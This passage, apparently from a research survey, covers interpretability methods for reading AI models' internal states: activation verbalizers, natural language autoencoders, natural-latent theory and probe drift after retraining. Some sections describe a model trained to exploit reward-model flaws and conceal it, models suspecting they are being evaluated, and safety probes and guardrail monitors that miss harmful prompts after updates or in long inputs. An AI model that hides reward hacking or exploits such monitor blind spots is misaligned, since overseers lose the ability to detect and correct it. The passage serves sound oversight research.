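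Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on fantasy biographies too, and its scores rose whether or not the target had been trained on them. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT scored 0.24 with a target trained on the biographies and 0.27 with one that was not. A verbalizer that used only information from the target should have scored zero in the second case.

These experiments used fairly small models and short factual questions. The verbalizers tested failed to convey information that only the target model had, but this doesn't show that every verbalizer must fail.

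### What reconstruction shows

Newer verbalizers are trained on more varied data. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on diverse tasks to answer questions about activations, and reports that they match or beat the best other interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) finds that current oracles still hallucinate and give vague answers. They are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle may answer correctly by recovering the input text from the activations.

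Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* need no questions. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a verbalizer turns an activation h into a text, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Both start as copies of the target and first learn from summaries written by Claude. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

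FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over many cases. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing h̄, and 1 is perfect. The trained systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score rules out texts unrelated to the activation, but it doesn't show that the remaining texts are true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can identify an activation while describing it wrongly, much as a misleading nickname can still pick out the right person. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose texts could be used to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

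Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, tested this by asking Claude for false summaries and starting training from them. The resulting system reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One possible reason for the high score is that the texts still quoted the last word of the input correctly, which helps reconstruction a great deal.

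Normal training leaves many false claims too. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' explanations had no support in the input text or contradicted it. Yet a separate model given only the explanations picked the true continuation of the input from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Some unsupported claims might correctly describe the target's plans, which the input text can't confirm. But many are clear errors, such as the wrong name for a singer whose real name is in the text.

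When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a text for helping to remove noise from an activation, which can credit information that the usual method misses. For example, if a text narrows the activation down to two opposite directions, the best single guess is their average, which is zero and no better than a guess made without the text. Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims, but it doesn't reward truth directly.

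The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction hardly suffered, so the information wasn't hidden in the exact wording. But a paraphrase keeps false claims, so it wouldn't expose a code in which a false claim stands for something else. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found such codes in small artificial settings where the truth about every activation was known. Replacing the original reconstructor with an independently trained one exposed them, because the new one could use the true claims but not most of the coded ones. On a released autoencoder, Dingeto replaced single claims with false alternatives and found that only about 2% of specific claims affected reconstruction. That is a lower bound, since the test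 misses some claims that matter.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, separate reading from answering. One model reconstructs the input text from an activation without seeing any question, and another answers questions from the reconstruction alone, so people can inspect what passes between them. On activations from Llama 3.1, the method scored 0.624, against 0.492 for the best earlier verbalizer. On short medical summaries, it invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, while earlier verbalizers did so in 87% to 99%. It found the right name in only 3%, and its accuracy on the patient's sex was 70%, the same as for a model given no information about the patient. These tests measure how well the method recovers the input, an ability that Li and colleagues showed to be insufficient. They don't test whether it can convey information that only the target model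 has.

### Controls that separate reading from inventing

Each of the following controls excludes a different way for a translator to succeed without reading the target's knowledge.

| Control | Result that favours reading | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | The translator fails when the target's weights are random | The translator does the whole task from a scrambled input | It adds facts that the trained target lacks |
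| Text-only baseline | Activations give better answers than the input text | The text and the translator's own knowledge are enough | The translator is merely better trained for the answer format |
| Planted knowledge | The translator outputs facts that only the target has learned | The facts come from the translator | It fails on knowledge of other kinds |
| Limited complexity | A simple translator succeeds on new cases | The translator memorises cases or does elaborate computation | Several simple mappings fit equally well |
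| Intervention | Changing the state changes the output as predicted | The information is present but has no effect | A powerful map creates the effect itself |

The controls work best together. The non-linear maps of Sutter and colleagues passed the intervention test perfectly but failed the random-network control, since they did just as well on networks with random weights. For planted knowledge, the reverse test is also useful. It puts the facts only in the translator, which should not output them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes another check that takes little work. It keeps the candidate answers fixed and swaps in the activations from a different input. If the ranking of the answers doesn't change, it doesn't depend on the activations.

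Anthropic's autoencoders have passed some demanding tests of this kind. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number but had a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the verbalizer's text to say that even numbers incurred a penalty, ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the increase was larger than with a change in a random direction. The edit mentioned only the reward, so it didn't simply promote the words of the desired answer.

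They also tested whether the texts reveal that a model suspects it is being evaluated. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic generally made mentions of this suspicion rarer, but the same pattern could appear if the verbalizer were inferring the suspicion from the prompt. Adding or subtracting a direction for "this is a test" inside the model gives better evidence, because the prompt stays the same. As predicted, the mentions became more frequent when the direction was added and less frequent when it was subtracted.

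Their auditing experiment is harder to interpret. The target was trained on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then trained to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. AI auditors with an autoencoder found the cause of this behavior without access to the training data. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its weights also contained traces of the documents. We can't tell from the auditors' success whether the verbalizer read the knowledge from the activations or recalled it from its own weights. This may not matter to an auditor, since the target has the same knowledge, but the planted-knowledge control would require a verbalizer without it.

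In the vault example, researchers could give the predictor readings from a scale under the pedestal and withhold them from the reporter and its trainers. If the reporter still detected thefts that left the picture unchanged, neither the video nor the reporter's own knowledge could explain its answers.

### The case for powerful translators

Strict limits on a translator have a cost. Suppose a network stores the state of two doors as x and y, with 1 for open and 0 for closed, and we want to know whether exactly one is open. A linear probe says yes when ax + by + c > 0. To be right in all four cases, it needs

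a + c > 0, b + c > 0, c ≤ 0 and a + b + c ≤ 0

Adding the first two conditions gives a + b + 2c > 0, and adding the last two gives a + b + 2c ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no linear probe works. A probe that can multiply does work, because it can compute x + y − 2xy, which is 1 when exactly one door is open and 0 otherwise.

Real networks also encode some things non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found this, including one on recurrent networks that store sequences and one on language models that use trigonometry to add numbers. They recommend linear maps only where there is reason to believe the concept is encoded linearly. A translator that can't compute anything will also miss answers that the state determines but are hard to extract.

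The probe that multiplies adds a valid inference from facts in the state. A verbalizer that guesses a person's country from their name adds a fact, which may be false and may differ from what the target has learned. For someone who wants to know about the world, only added facts are a danger. A limit on complexity restricts both inferences and added facts, while the planted-knowledge control is aimed at added facts.

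Dingeto suggests changing the target model instead, so that a simple translator is enough. The method trains small linear probes along with the target to keep chosen content easy to read. In a language model with 160 million parameters, a new probe could distinguish true claims about that content from false ones, even after an adversary had edited the text to include false claims while still giving a good reconstruction. The probe scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, while a probe on an ordinary model scored 0.51. But people have to choose the content in advance.

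A powerful translator can also be useful before anyone trusts it. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the autoencoder's texts mentioned Russian well before the reply, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led Anthropic's researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They then found such examples in the training data.

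## Concepts that are guaranteed to translate

Controls such as planted knowledge can expose a faulty translator only after someone has trained it. Some researchers take a more theoretical approach and ask which concepts any good predictor must have, whatever terms it uses internally. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give conditions under which one observer can be sure, without inspecting another observer's model, that its own concept is a function of the other's. If the other observer is a machine and these conditions hold, the machine's state determines the value of the first observer's concept.

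### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose the observers are a person and a machine that both predict two things, X₁ and X₂, such as the readings of a camera and of a scale under the pedestal. They agree on the probability of every combination of readings. Each explains the readings with a *latent*, an unobserved variable in its model. The person's latent might be whether the diamond is on the pedestal, while the machine's may be something no person has a word for.

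A latent Λ has the property of *mediation* if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so that anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. The bias of a die mediates between its rolls. A latent Λ′ has the property of *redundancy* if each observation alone determines it:

Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is redundant in this sense, because any small patch of a photograph of its frame shows it. A latent with both properties is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can find the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, one chunk gives us no further information about distant chunks.

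Their central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant latent. Suppose Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, and fix a value λ of Λ. Given λ, the observations are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both are equal to Λ′, so they always agree. Let p be the probability, given λ, that Λ′ has some value v. Then

p = P(f₁(X₁) = v and f₂(X₂) = v | λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = v | λ) · P(f₂(X₂) = v | λ) = p²

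Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so each value of Λ′ is either certain or impossible once we know λ. Λ′ is therefore a function of Λ.

The theorem on guaranteed translation now follows. Assume that the person's latent and the machine's latent both mediate. Then the person's latent is a function of the machine's, whichever mediating latent the machine uses, if and only if the person's latent is natural. The "if" part is the theorem just proved. For the "only if" part, X₁ is itself a mediator, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing about X₂ from hearing X₁ again. The machine may therefore use X₁ as its latent, so the person's latent must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂, so it is redundant.

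An exact case shows what the guarantee covers. Let A be whether the diamond is on the pedestal, B the brightness of the room and C the temperature of the scale, all independent of one another. The camera shows A and B, and the scale shows A and C:

X₁ = (A, B) and X₂ = (A, C)

| The person's latent | Does it mediate? | Is it redundant? | Is it a function of every latent the machine may use? |
|---|---|---|---|
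| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (A, B) | Yes | No, the scale doesn't show B | No, the machine may use A alone |

Whether the machine uses A, (A, B), (A, C) or something more elaborate, A is a function of what it uses. If the machine uses A alone, no function of A can recover the brightness, because B is independent of A.

Redundancy is enough to guarantee that the answer to a single question translates. Suppose A also records whether a ring lies beside the diamond. The diamond's presence then no longer mediates between the two readings, because the ring also links them. But the diamond's presence can still be determined from either reading, so every mediator determines it. A natural latent determines every redundant latent, so it is the most detailed latent with this guarantee.

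### When the conditions hold only roughly

The approximate version measures errors in bits. The entropy H(Λ′ | Λ) is the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once we know Λ, and it is zero exactly when Λ′ is a function of Λ. Suppose that, given Λ, the observations still share at most ε_med bits of information, and that each observation alone leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′. Then

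H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is the sum of the part that learning X₁ would remove and the part that would remain. The remaining part is at most ε_red. The removed part is at most the information that X₁ gives about X₂ and Λ′ together once Λ is known. This information is at most ε_med for X₂, plus ε_red for the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once X₂ is also known.

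Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and finds the median of each batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, meaning that they are independent given the bias. The first batch's median is nearly redundant because the second batch usually has the same median, and knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

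A rough check gives a similar figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously uncertain only for biases between about 0.47 and 0.53. These make up 6% of the possibilities and carry roughly one bit of uncertainty each, which averages to about 0.06 bits overall. With ε_med = 0 and ε_red ≈ 0.058, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The true bound is half that, because the first batch determines its own median exactly and contributes no error.

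Some approximation is nearly always necessary. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the observations are independent given that common value. Ordinary noise is enough to prevent this. If the camera and the scale each misreport whether the diamond is present 1% of the time, independently, every combination of readings is possible. Only a constant is then exactly redundant, and a constant doesn't explain why the readings usually agree. If the diamond is equally likely to be present or absent, each reading leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about its presence, and the bound is 0.16 bits.

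In a looser, stochastic kind of natural latent, each observation must carry as much information about the latent as both observations do together, but need not determine it. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever an approximate latent of this kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too. An update to the online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in that proof, and the question is still open.

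### Agreeing on the observations and their probabilities

Which concepts are guaranteed to translate depends on the choice of X₁ and X₂. The camera and scale together supply four numbers, A, B, A and C. If we group the two copies of A as one observation and B and C as the other, the observations are independent, and the only natural latent is a constant. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the diamond's presence can be translated, even though its presence hasn't changed.

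The error bound also grows with the number of observations, so treating a thousand die rolls as separate observations gives a poor bound. Wentworth and Lorell get a better one by treating the first 500 rolls as one observation and the last 500 as another.

The assumption that both observers make the same predictions is more fragile. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier online post, gives a counterexample with a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost sure that the output copies the input, and the other is almost sure that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either agent's mind. Yet their concepts differ by a million bits, because the whole message is very nearly a natural latent for the first agent and a constant is very nearly one for the second, with errors of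 around a billionth of a bit.

One reader doubted that this is a defect, arguing that a single clever experiment can decide between two theories of the brain, and that researchers who read about it should reorganise their concepts. Another comment suggested that a realistic agent would keep both hypotheses about the channel, with separate concepts for each. The post proposes constructing the latents differently, so that the two agents disagree by only about 100 bits about what each value of a latent implies. An added proof extends this to other cases, but its bound worsens as the number of observations grows.

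For ELK, the example means that similar forecasts alone don't establish that a person and a predictor share concepts. If hidden tampering is common in one's model and almost impossible in the other's, "what the camera shows" may be a natural latent for only one of them.

### What this guarantees in the vault

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss the SmartVault, but their theorem applies to an idealised predictor. Let X₁ be the pictures so far and X₂ the pictures to come. The predictor computes its state from X₁. If it forecasts X₂ as well as anyone could from X₁, then X₁ adds no information about X₂ beyond what the state provides, so the state mediates between X₁ and X₂. Any fact that can be determined from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone is therefore a function of the state.

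Suppose the early pictures show a theft, a screen then covers the lens, and such screens always rip eventually. The early and later pictures both reveal the theft, so it is redundant and the predictor's state must register it. This turns Christiano and colleagues' informal argument about the ripped screen into a proof. If the screen never rips, the later pictures don't reveal the theft, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

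Real predictors fall short of the best possible forecast, and the bound includes this shortfall as ε_med. For a network that forecasts whole videos, it may be thousands of bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most one bit, so the bound would be useless. The bound becomes useful again if X₂ is much smaller, such as whether the diamond is visible next week, but then the theorem shows little more than that a predictor that can forecast the sighting has the information needed to do so.

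A second weakness is that the guarantee limits only the average error, so a translation can still fail in rare cases. Suppose the scale is always right, but one in a thousand pictures that show the diamond in place is faked to hide a theft. Seeing the diamond in a picture then leaves about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether it is there, so the diamond's presence is very nearly a natural latent. The machine may still use the camera picture alone as its latent. A translation from that latent would miss every hidden theft and stay within the guaranteed error.

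The exact guarantee avoids this weakness by covering only facts that the picture alone reveals, which a sufficiently careful viewer could also have found there. One could instead choose observations that nobody looks at, such as the detailed physical states of two parts of the diamond, each of which would reveal that the diamond is present. The person and the machine would then have to agree in their predictions about those states, but a network trained on camera pictures may never have learned to predict them.

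Even where the theorem applies, it only proves that a translating function exists, not that a practical probe could compute it. It also doesn't show that the word "diamond" refers to the latent in question. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the observers still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

That last task may be easier than it sounds, because if two latents are both natural over the same observations, each is a function of the other and they differ only in the names of their values. The values of a yes-or-no latent can be matched in only two ways, and one labelled scene is enough to choose between them. This could explain why babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which Wentworth and Lorell cite as evidence. A baby must do most of the work of picking out possible meanings before hearing the word.

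They also expect many minds and machines to use natural latents without being told to. A system that must pass its information through a narrow channel has reason to keep only what one observation implies about another, and a system that must cope with faulty inputs has reason to rely on what many inputs reveal. They cite the human-readable structure found in neural networks and evidence that different networks develop similar representations. But these networks mostly learn from text and pictures that people made, so they may share our concepts for that reason, and not because modeling the world requires them.

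### Condensation

A natural latent captures what a set of observations have in common, but a vocabulary contains many concepts that apply to different, overlapping parts of the world. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, covers whole systems of latents. Demski's introduction, *Condensation*, compares such a system to the notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk never fetches more text than necessary.

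Kirchner gives a small example in *Elementary condensation* (2026). A coin toss decides whether a three-word text is about animals or tools, and each word is then one of two for that topic, such as "cat" or "dog" for animals. One bit specifies the topic, and one more bit per word specifies which of the two words it is. Answering a question about the first two words therefore takes three bits.

| How the notebooks are organised | Bits fetched for words 1 and 2 |
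|---|---|
| One notebook for each word, with the topic repeated in each | 4 |
| A topic notebook tagged with all three words, and one notebook for each word | 3 |
| The same, but with the topic notebook tagged only with words 2 and 3 | 4 |

In the last arrangement, the notebook for word 1 has to include the topic as well, so the clerk fetches it twice.

A condensation is *perfect* if, for any combination of questions, the clerk never fetches more information than the answers contain. Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations of the same data correspond. For any group of questions, the notebooks tagged with every question in the group, and possibly others, together contain the same information in both systems, although each system may divide it differently among them. An approximate version of the result covers nearly perfect condensations. The topic in Kirchner's example is also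 a natural latent, since any one word reveals it and the words are independent once the topic is known.

Perfect condensation is sometimes impossible. Take two doors, each equally likely to be open or closed, and an alarm that sounds when exactly one is open. Any two of these three facts are independent, so they share no information that a single notebook could hold for both. Each fact therefore needs its own one-bit notebook. But any two facts determine the third, so a visitor who asks about all three needs only two bits, but the clerk fetches three.

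Eisenstat's later survey of open problems, *Research directions in condensation* (2026), relaxes the requirements. In an *almost perfect* condensation, a latent must be recoverable from enough of the relevant observations, but not necessarily from a single one. Two such systems may not match concept for concept, but a small set of latents in one still determines each latent in the other. For example, two people might summarise a long random walk by recording its position at a few moments, then at moments in between. If they choose different moments, none of their records coincide, but a few of one person's records nearly determine each of the other's. A human word might likewise correspond to a small group of machine concepts. Eisenstat describes the definition as somewhat arbitrary and the survey's example of an almost perfect condensation as artificial.

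Kirchner made a first attempt to apply the score to language models. On the openings of children's stories, features from sparse autoencoders scored better than those from principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation, and both beat random directions. Principal components scored better on prompts in which the first of several words reappears at the end, where the features had to capture which of 50 possible words came first. The autoencoder's best features each detected a single word, such as "gym" or "pen", whereas each principal component divided the whole list roughly into two groups. Kirchner did not test whether two systems with good scores find the same concepts, which is the claim that matters most for translation.

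Demski also points out that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, since the clerk may do any amount of work to decode a notebook. Two condensations could therefore correspond through a function that nobody can compute in practice. The theorem on natural latents has the same limitation.

### When a person and a machine reason in parallel

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, start from a proposed translation and ask how to check it. Let m be the machine's inference from inputs to outputs, h a person's inference, and τ a translation from the machine's terms into the person's. The machine is interpretable to that person if, for every input x,

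τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Translating the machine's output must give the same result as translating its input and letting a person reason from there. This condition is called *inference equivariance*. For example, suppose the machine receives two numbers about a picture of a digit that is either 0 or 1. These numbers translate as "not a one, not red", and a person concludes that the digit is 0 and therefore even. The machine outputs 1, which translates as "even", so the two routes agree.

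Causal abstraction uses a similar comparison, but it involves changing the machine's internal variables as well as running it. Without such changes, the condition is easy to meet. Barbiero and colleagues observe that every function is interpretable in principle, because one only needs to find a suitable τ and h.

The human simulator can also meet this condition. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and hung a perfect picture of it in place in front of the camera, and the machine predicts the state of the vault an hour later. The indirect map c* translates the present state as "diamond in place", so a person infers that the diamond will still be there in an hour. The picture is still in front of the lens in the machine's predicted state, so c* translates that state as "diamond in place" too. Both routes therefore give the same wrong answer.

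Barbiero and colleagues therefore add a condition on meaning, based on a definition of concepts from formal concept analysis. Take a set of objects and a set of sentences that may be true of them. For a set of sentences T, let β(T) be all the objects of which every sentence in T is true. For a set of objects M, let γ(M) be all the sentences that are true of every object in M. A concept is a pair (T, M) that is *closed*, meaning that

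M = β(T) and T = γ(M)

Consider three objects from a jeweller's shop:

| Object | Sparkles | Scratches glass | Is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ruby | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Glass copy of the diamond | Yes | No | No |

The sentence "scratches glass" is true of the diamond and the ruby. Both stones also sparkle, so the closed pair consists of those two stones and the sentences "sparkles" and "scratches glass". Adding "is red" gives a narrower concept that covers only the ruby.

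Barbiero and colleagues call a translation *sound* if it preserves this closure on a given set of objects, so that the translated sentences pick out the same things as the originals. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it as "unum" (one) is not. Database theory uses the word differently, for a procedure that returns only guaranteed answers.

Soundness depends on which objects one includes. Suppose the machine has a term G that is true of everything that sparkles. If the shop contained only the diamond and the ruby, translating G as "scratches glass" would be sound, because both stones sparkle and scratch glass. Including the glass copy makes the translation unsound, because the copy sparkles but does not scratch glass. In the vault, only a hidden theft would expose the human simulator in the same way.

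Barbiero and colleagues recognise that several sound translations can exist. In one of their examples, the machine's "unum" corresponds to the English "zero" and its "nulla" to "one", and the two routes still agree on whether the digit is even. This is a reasoning shortcut like the flipped reading of the doors, so a further step, such as training on labelled concepts, is also needed here to choose between the translations.

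### How many cases someone has to check

Checking the condition on every possible input is hopeless. A picture of 10 × 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. (Barbiero and colleagues say this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but by the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ that would take about 266 pixels.) Their theorem on *bounded verification* states when fewer checks are enough. With D input features, one can verify inference equivariance in fewer than exp(D) steps if and only if there are K concepts, with K smaller than D, such that

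- the concepts keep all the information in the input that is relevant to the output,
- the input adds nothing about the output once the concepts are known, and
- the translation is sound for every concept and for the output.

One direction of the proof works by counting. K yes-or-no concepts have 2ᴷ combinations, and each combination needs checking only once because all inputs that share it give the same output. Ten concepts would require 1,024 checks instead of 10³⁰.

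The converse is less convincing. It assumes that verification means checking a table row by row, but a mathematical proof about a simple function can cover every input at once. The count also assumes that the machine assigns the right concepts to each input, which is the hard step. In the vault, once a reporter has correctly extracted "stolen, camera covered" from the predictor's state, the theorem makes the remaining step to "not on the pedestal" easy to check, but hardly anyone would doubt that step.

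*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) expands the account to four conditions. It keeps inference equivariance, compression to the relevant information and preservation of concepts, and adds that the model must be of a kind the user can reason about. For example, a student who can only think in weighted sums cannot simulate a model that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is on, but a researcher who also uses functions with bends in them can, so the model is interpretable only to the researcher. Barbiero and colleagues hypothesize, but do not prove, that these four conditions are enough, and they concede that future work may reveal others.

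The two approaches start from opposite ends:

| | Natural latents | Inference equivariance with sound translation |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Two observations | Concepts, objects and a proposed translation |
| Main assumption | Person and machine make the same predictions, and the machine's latent explains how the observations are related | The concepts capture everything relevant to the output, and the translation is sound |
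| What follows | Some function translates the machine's latent into the person's concept | A limited number of checks shows whether person and machine reach the same conclusions |
| When it covers a hidden theft | If each observation reveals the theft | If the objects include hidden thefts with correct descriptions |

Researchers could look for human concepts that are redundant across several independent sensors, since any sufficiently good predictor of those sensors should contain them. They could then train a translator for these concepts and check its soundness on staged fakes. For example, a scale, a thermal camera and a guard's inspection would each reveal a theft that fools the main camera. The predictor would have to forecast all of them, because a latent variable that explains only the main camera's pictures can omit the theft.

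## Detecting that a mapping has drifted

A translator that passes every check on staged fakes has passed them for one version of the predictor, one range of scenes and one meaning of each word. Any of these can change later, and the mapping can then be wrong although nobody has touched it:

- **The machine changes.** Engineers retrain the vault's predictor, which now stores the diamond's location differently.
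- **The inputs change.** The museum installs new lamps, and scenes now produce activations unlike those on which the engineers trained the reporter.
- **The human terms change.** The museum has always had patrol robots, and its staff begin to count them as guards. The reporter still answers by the old definition.

### Why outputs can hide a retrained machine

If the predictor's pictures stay the same after retraining, one might think that a probe on its activations is safe. A short calculation shows that it may not be. Suppose that one layer passes on the activations h, and the next step multiplies them by a matrix W. Retraining rotates the activations by R and changes the matrix to WR⁻¹. Then

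(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh

Everything after this step receives the same numbers as before, so no test of the network's behaviour can reveal the change. But a fixed-weight probe on this layer now receives Rh instead of h.

How much the rotation weakens a probe depends on the angle. Suppose a theft moves the activations by a distance a in the direction u. A probe that measures movement along u reads a. After the rotation R, a theft moves the activations along Ru, and the probe reads only a cos θ, where θ is the angle between u and Ru. If random variation has the same spread σ in all directions, the rotation doesn't change that spread, so the probe's signal-to-noise ratio falls from a/σ to (a/σ) cos θ. Tsatsos (2026) derives the same rule in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*.

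The table shows this calculation for a theft that moves the activations by three standard deviations. The threshold is fixed so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary scenes, and the rotation leaves the average ordinary scene in place.

| Angle | Signal left | Chance that a theft scores above an ordinary scene | Thefts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 98% | 75% |
| 30° | 87% | 97% | 61% |
| 60° | 50% | 86% | 20% |
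| 90° | 0% | 50% | 1% |

At 30° the probe still ranks scenes almost as well as before, but it misses about a fifth of the thefts it used to catch. Beyond 90° it scores thefts lower than ordinary scenes.

### Probes before and after retraining

Tsatsos tested the rule on four base models, which are language models not yet trained as assistants. Tsatsos trained a probe to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that use the same alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process, then applied it unchanged to two successors of each model, a chat version and a version trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. In these successors, the direction from harmless to harmful had turned by 17° to 35°.

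For the reasoning models, the probe kept 88–98% of its separation, more than the 82–86% that the rule predicts. Across all the successors, its AUC, the chance that a harmful request scores above a harmless one, changed by −0.011 to +0.027. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and part of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the probe's scores. Tsatsos concludes that the angle is a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

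*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found far more damage. Duan trained probes for four concepts on two models and kept them fixed through twelve kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a network's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43–54%. Probes for private personal data degraded most. New probes trained on the updated activations typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC, which shows that the information had usually survived.

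The two studies used activations from different parts of the prompt, which may explain some of the disagreement. Tsatsos averaged them over the last eight tokens (words or parts of words) of the request. Duan used the last token of the whole formatted prompt, where the model is about to reply. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared both kinds of position in six base models and their final versions, testing whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Probes moved between versions lost at most 0.15 standard deviations of separation on average at any depth on the tokens of the text, but they lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network at the position where the model answers.

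Many of the probes already had the highest measurable score on the text, so a loss could show up mainly on short chat messages, where the largest was 0.16. Laubrock also rescaled each version's activations separately, so the result applies to the probe's direction but not its threshold.

Further training affected the models' own answers differently from the probes' results. On average, it made the models worse at telling AI texts from human ones, although probes could still separate them. Several base models answered badly on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" until further training corrected their answers, even though probes could read the truth of these statements almost perfectly in every model.

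Laubrock then copied activations between versions of two models. From the middle of the network onward, copying activations at the tokens after the text transferred the change in the authorship answers, but copying activations at the text's own tokens did not. In one of the models, the text's activations also contributed in lower layers. Whether a model's answers have changed is therefore weak evidence of whether a probe on the text has drifted.

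A probe also needs a threshold, and a threshold set on one version of a model may not suit the next. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and measured what happened after 16 public model updates, testing two of the updates on two datasets. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. When Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model became a chat model, that share rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC changed by only 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 tests.

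The opposite failure, in which the probe misses harmful prompts, is more dangerous. Between two versions of Mistral's chat model, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, while its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. AUC measures how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, so someone who checked only that would have seen almost no change. Shire and Kim could explain most of the changes in false alarms by the new average and spread of the scores for harmless prompts.

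Some probes still work after the model has trained much further. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will solve a task correctly. One probe, trained at step 400,000 of the Apertus model's training, still had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. The AUC of another type of probe fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later versions of a model.

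### New inputs and new meanings

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the work behind these probes, which focused on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that contained a harmful request among whole code repositories.

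| Probe | Attacks missed in short prompts | Attacks missed in long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Averages its score over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Learns how much weight to give each token | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Learns weights, then takes the highest average over short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The model was the same throughout. Averaging the probe's scores fails because a 100-token request makes up only one part in 9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. Taking the highest score instead can cause false alarms. One probe that did this caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

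New inputs can even reverse what a probe's score means. In Laubrock's study, probes trained to recognise AI-written newspaper text tended to rank AI-written chat messages as more human than human-written ones. Features that marked AI writing in newspaper text marked human writing in the chats.

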